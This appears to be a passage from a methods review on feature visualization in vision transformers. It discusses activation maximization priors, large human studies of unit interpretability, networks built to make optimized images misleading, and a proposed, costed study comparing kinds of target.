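In the CLIP test on ViT-L/16, every method targeted a class score, yet recognition ranged from 1.67 to 68.17 percent. VITAL's reference photographs may account for much of that range, but methods that don't use them also differ widely. On ViT-L/32, *Plug-In Inversion* reached 38.47 percent, compared with 10.30 percent for the Fourier method. Changing the prior can therefore make an illegible target fairly legible. If one method produces noise for a query coordinate, the cause could be the query, the method or a poor match between them.

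Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the same trade-off in terms of probability. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a natural image $x$, and $J(x)$ the activation. Among all distributions of images that reach a given average activation, the one closest to natural images (in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference) has the form

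$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta J(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the activation. The connection to the usual objective takes one more step. If the penalty $R$ stands in for improbability, so that $p(x) \propto e^{-R(x)}$, then

$$\log q(x) = \frac{J(x) - \lambda R(x)}{\lambda} + \text{constant}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Activation maximization with a penalty therefore searches for the single most probable image under $q$. Each such image reflects both the target and the prior. The balance between them depends on $\lambda$ and on the target's scale, so using the same settings for every target can give the prior more influence on some images than on others.

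The most probable image may also be unlike a typical sample from $q$, which is one of Zhou and colleagues' objections to activation maximization. They instead sample with a diffusion model, which shares some drawbacks with other generative priors.

### Random units and 130,000 responses

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) report the largest human study of individual units in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of these responses passed their quality checks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then decided which of two photographs activates it more. The sets of nine were either photographs or optimized images.

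Zimmermann and colleagues drew the units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. In their two vision transformers, a ViT-B and a CLIP ViT-B, they drew only from the feedforward layers, citing Ghiasi and colleagues as the reason. They therefore took the ranking of targets as given and did not compare feedforward neurons with queries, keys, values or stream coordinates.

For the two transformers, they also used only photographs as explanations. Standard optimization produced incoherent images, and they rejected Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe because its large added noise was "effectively performing a random search in image space". When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. "Random search" seems too strong, since every step still follows a gradient and the published noise schedule falls to zero by the end. Still, the observation means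 that legible feedforward images depend heavily on one part of the prior, the added noise.

With photographs as explanations, participants got about 80 percent of the answers right for most networks. They scored lower on the ViTs and the convolutional ConvNeXt than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study, although most differences between networks weren't significant. For the seven convolutional networks, participants saw both photographs and optimized images, and the photographs always helped more.

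The study did find that units in later feedforward layers of the CLIP ViT were clearly easier to interpret than those in earlier ones. The trend was much weaker in the ViT trained on ImageNet. Differences in depth can therefore distort a comparison of neurons with stream coordinates in a CLIP model unless both come from the same blocks.

An 80 percent score also depends on an easy test, in which the two photographs come from the extremes of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test in two convolutional networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when photographs served as explanations, and fell close to the 50 percent expected from guessing when optimized images did. An optimized image may therefore show what activates a unit most without helping much to explain the rest of its behaviour.

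Human studies on this scale are expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a score that needs no human raters and correlates well with the human measurements. According to a companion web page, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks. Those human data include no transformer units outside the feedforward layers and no optimized images for ViTs, so they can't confirm that the score would rank a ViT's components as people would. A small human study should therefore come before any large automatic comparison.

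### Clear images that mislead

A legible image is useful only if it also accurately shows what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that it may not, by building networks whose optimized images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks behave on photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process optimized images quite differently from natural ones.

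A simplified version of such a unit computes

$$a(x) = (1 - g(x))\,A(x) + g(x)\,B(x)$$

where $g$ is close to 0 for photographs and close to 1 for the unnatural images that a search passes through. If $A$ detects gravel and $B$ detects eyes, the search can produce a clear picture of eyes for a unit that responds to gravel in every photograph. Raters would call the picture legible, and they would be wrong about the unit. Training is unlikely to produce anything so neat, but a unit could respond to different things in the two kinds of image without anyone designing it that way.

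Fel and colleagues partly answer this work, which they list among several criticisms of feature visualization. They attribute the main criticism, that photographs explain units better, to unrealistic images and to using those images in isolation. They recommend combining the images with other methods, as they do by showing photograph crops beside their own concept images. This sets a condition for using the images but doesn't refute the criticism. More realistic images can't settle the matter either, since Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

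Ghiasi and colleagues' gravel neuron passes this kind of check because its activation map for the lizard photograph is bright over the stones. A stronger check would be to cover the stones in several photographs and see whether the activation falls.

Photographs can reveal that an optimized image is misleading, but they don't always identify the right explanation, because features often occur together in them.

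### A fair comparison of targets

A study could compare five kinds of target in the same ViT-B/16: feedforward neurons, stream coordinates, query coordinates, value coordinates and SAE features. It would draw blocks at random, then draw a random unit of each kind from each block. It would count every unit drawn, including those whose search fails.

Researchers should put the same effort into tuning each kind of target, rather than use the same settings for all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that the best settings can differ even between two units in one layer. For each unit, they used the strongest diversity term that still let the optimized images activate it at least as much as any photograph did. The same rule would work for the smoothing penalty, even for targets with different scales. The jitter range also needs tuning, because heavy jitter nearly erases targets that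 are close to linear filters. Researchers should choose these settings on separate units and fix the selection rule in advance, so that nobody tunes one kind of target until its pictures look good.

The study should try at least three ways of combining positions: the sum, the maximum and one central patch. It should rank photographs by the same rule it uses for the optimized image.

Participants would then predict which of two photographs activates the target more, without knowing what kind of target it is. One photograph should come from the upper part of the target's range and the other from the middle. Using the bottom of the range would be unfair to stream coordinates, because their negative values may correspond to a second pattern, while a silent neuron has no such pattern. Some participants would see optimized images as examples, some would see top photographs, and some would see no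 examples. A few others should see images that belong to a different unit, because if these help as much as the target's own images, the benefit has nothing to do with the target.

The photograph group helps to explain why people fail to predict a coordinate from its optimized images. If they can predict a query coordinate from its top photographs but not from its optimized images, the search or the prior is probably at fault. If they can't predict it from either, the coordinate may not respond to anything a person can recognize, and a better prior is unlikely to fix that.

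Zimmermann and colleagues used 84 units per network and 30 responses per unit, enough to detect differences of about 10 percentage points. Testing 84 units for each of the five kinds of target, with three aggregation rules and two baselines (photographs and no images), would require 63,000 usable responses at 30 per unit in each condition. At 40 trials per person and the $2.79 they paid each participant, this would cost about $4,400 before platform fees, or $7,700 if the same share of responses failed the quality checks as in their study. Making four images per unit under each rule would take up to 126 hours on the graphics card that Ghiasi and colleagues used, plus tuning time.
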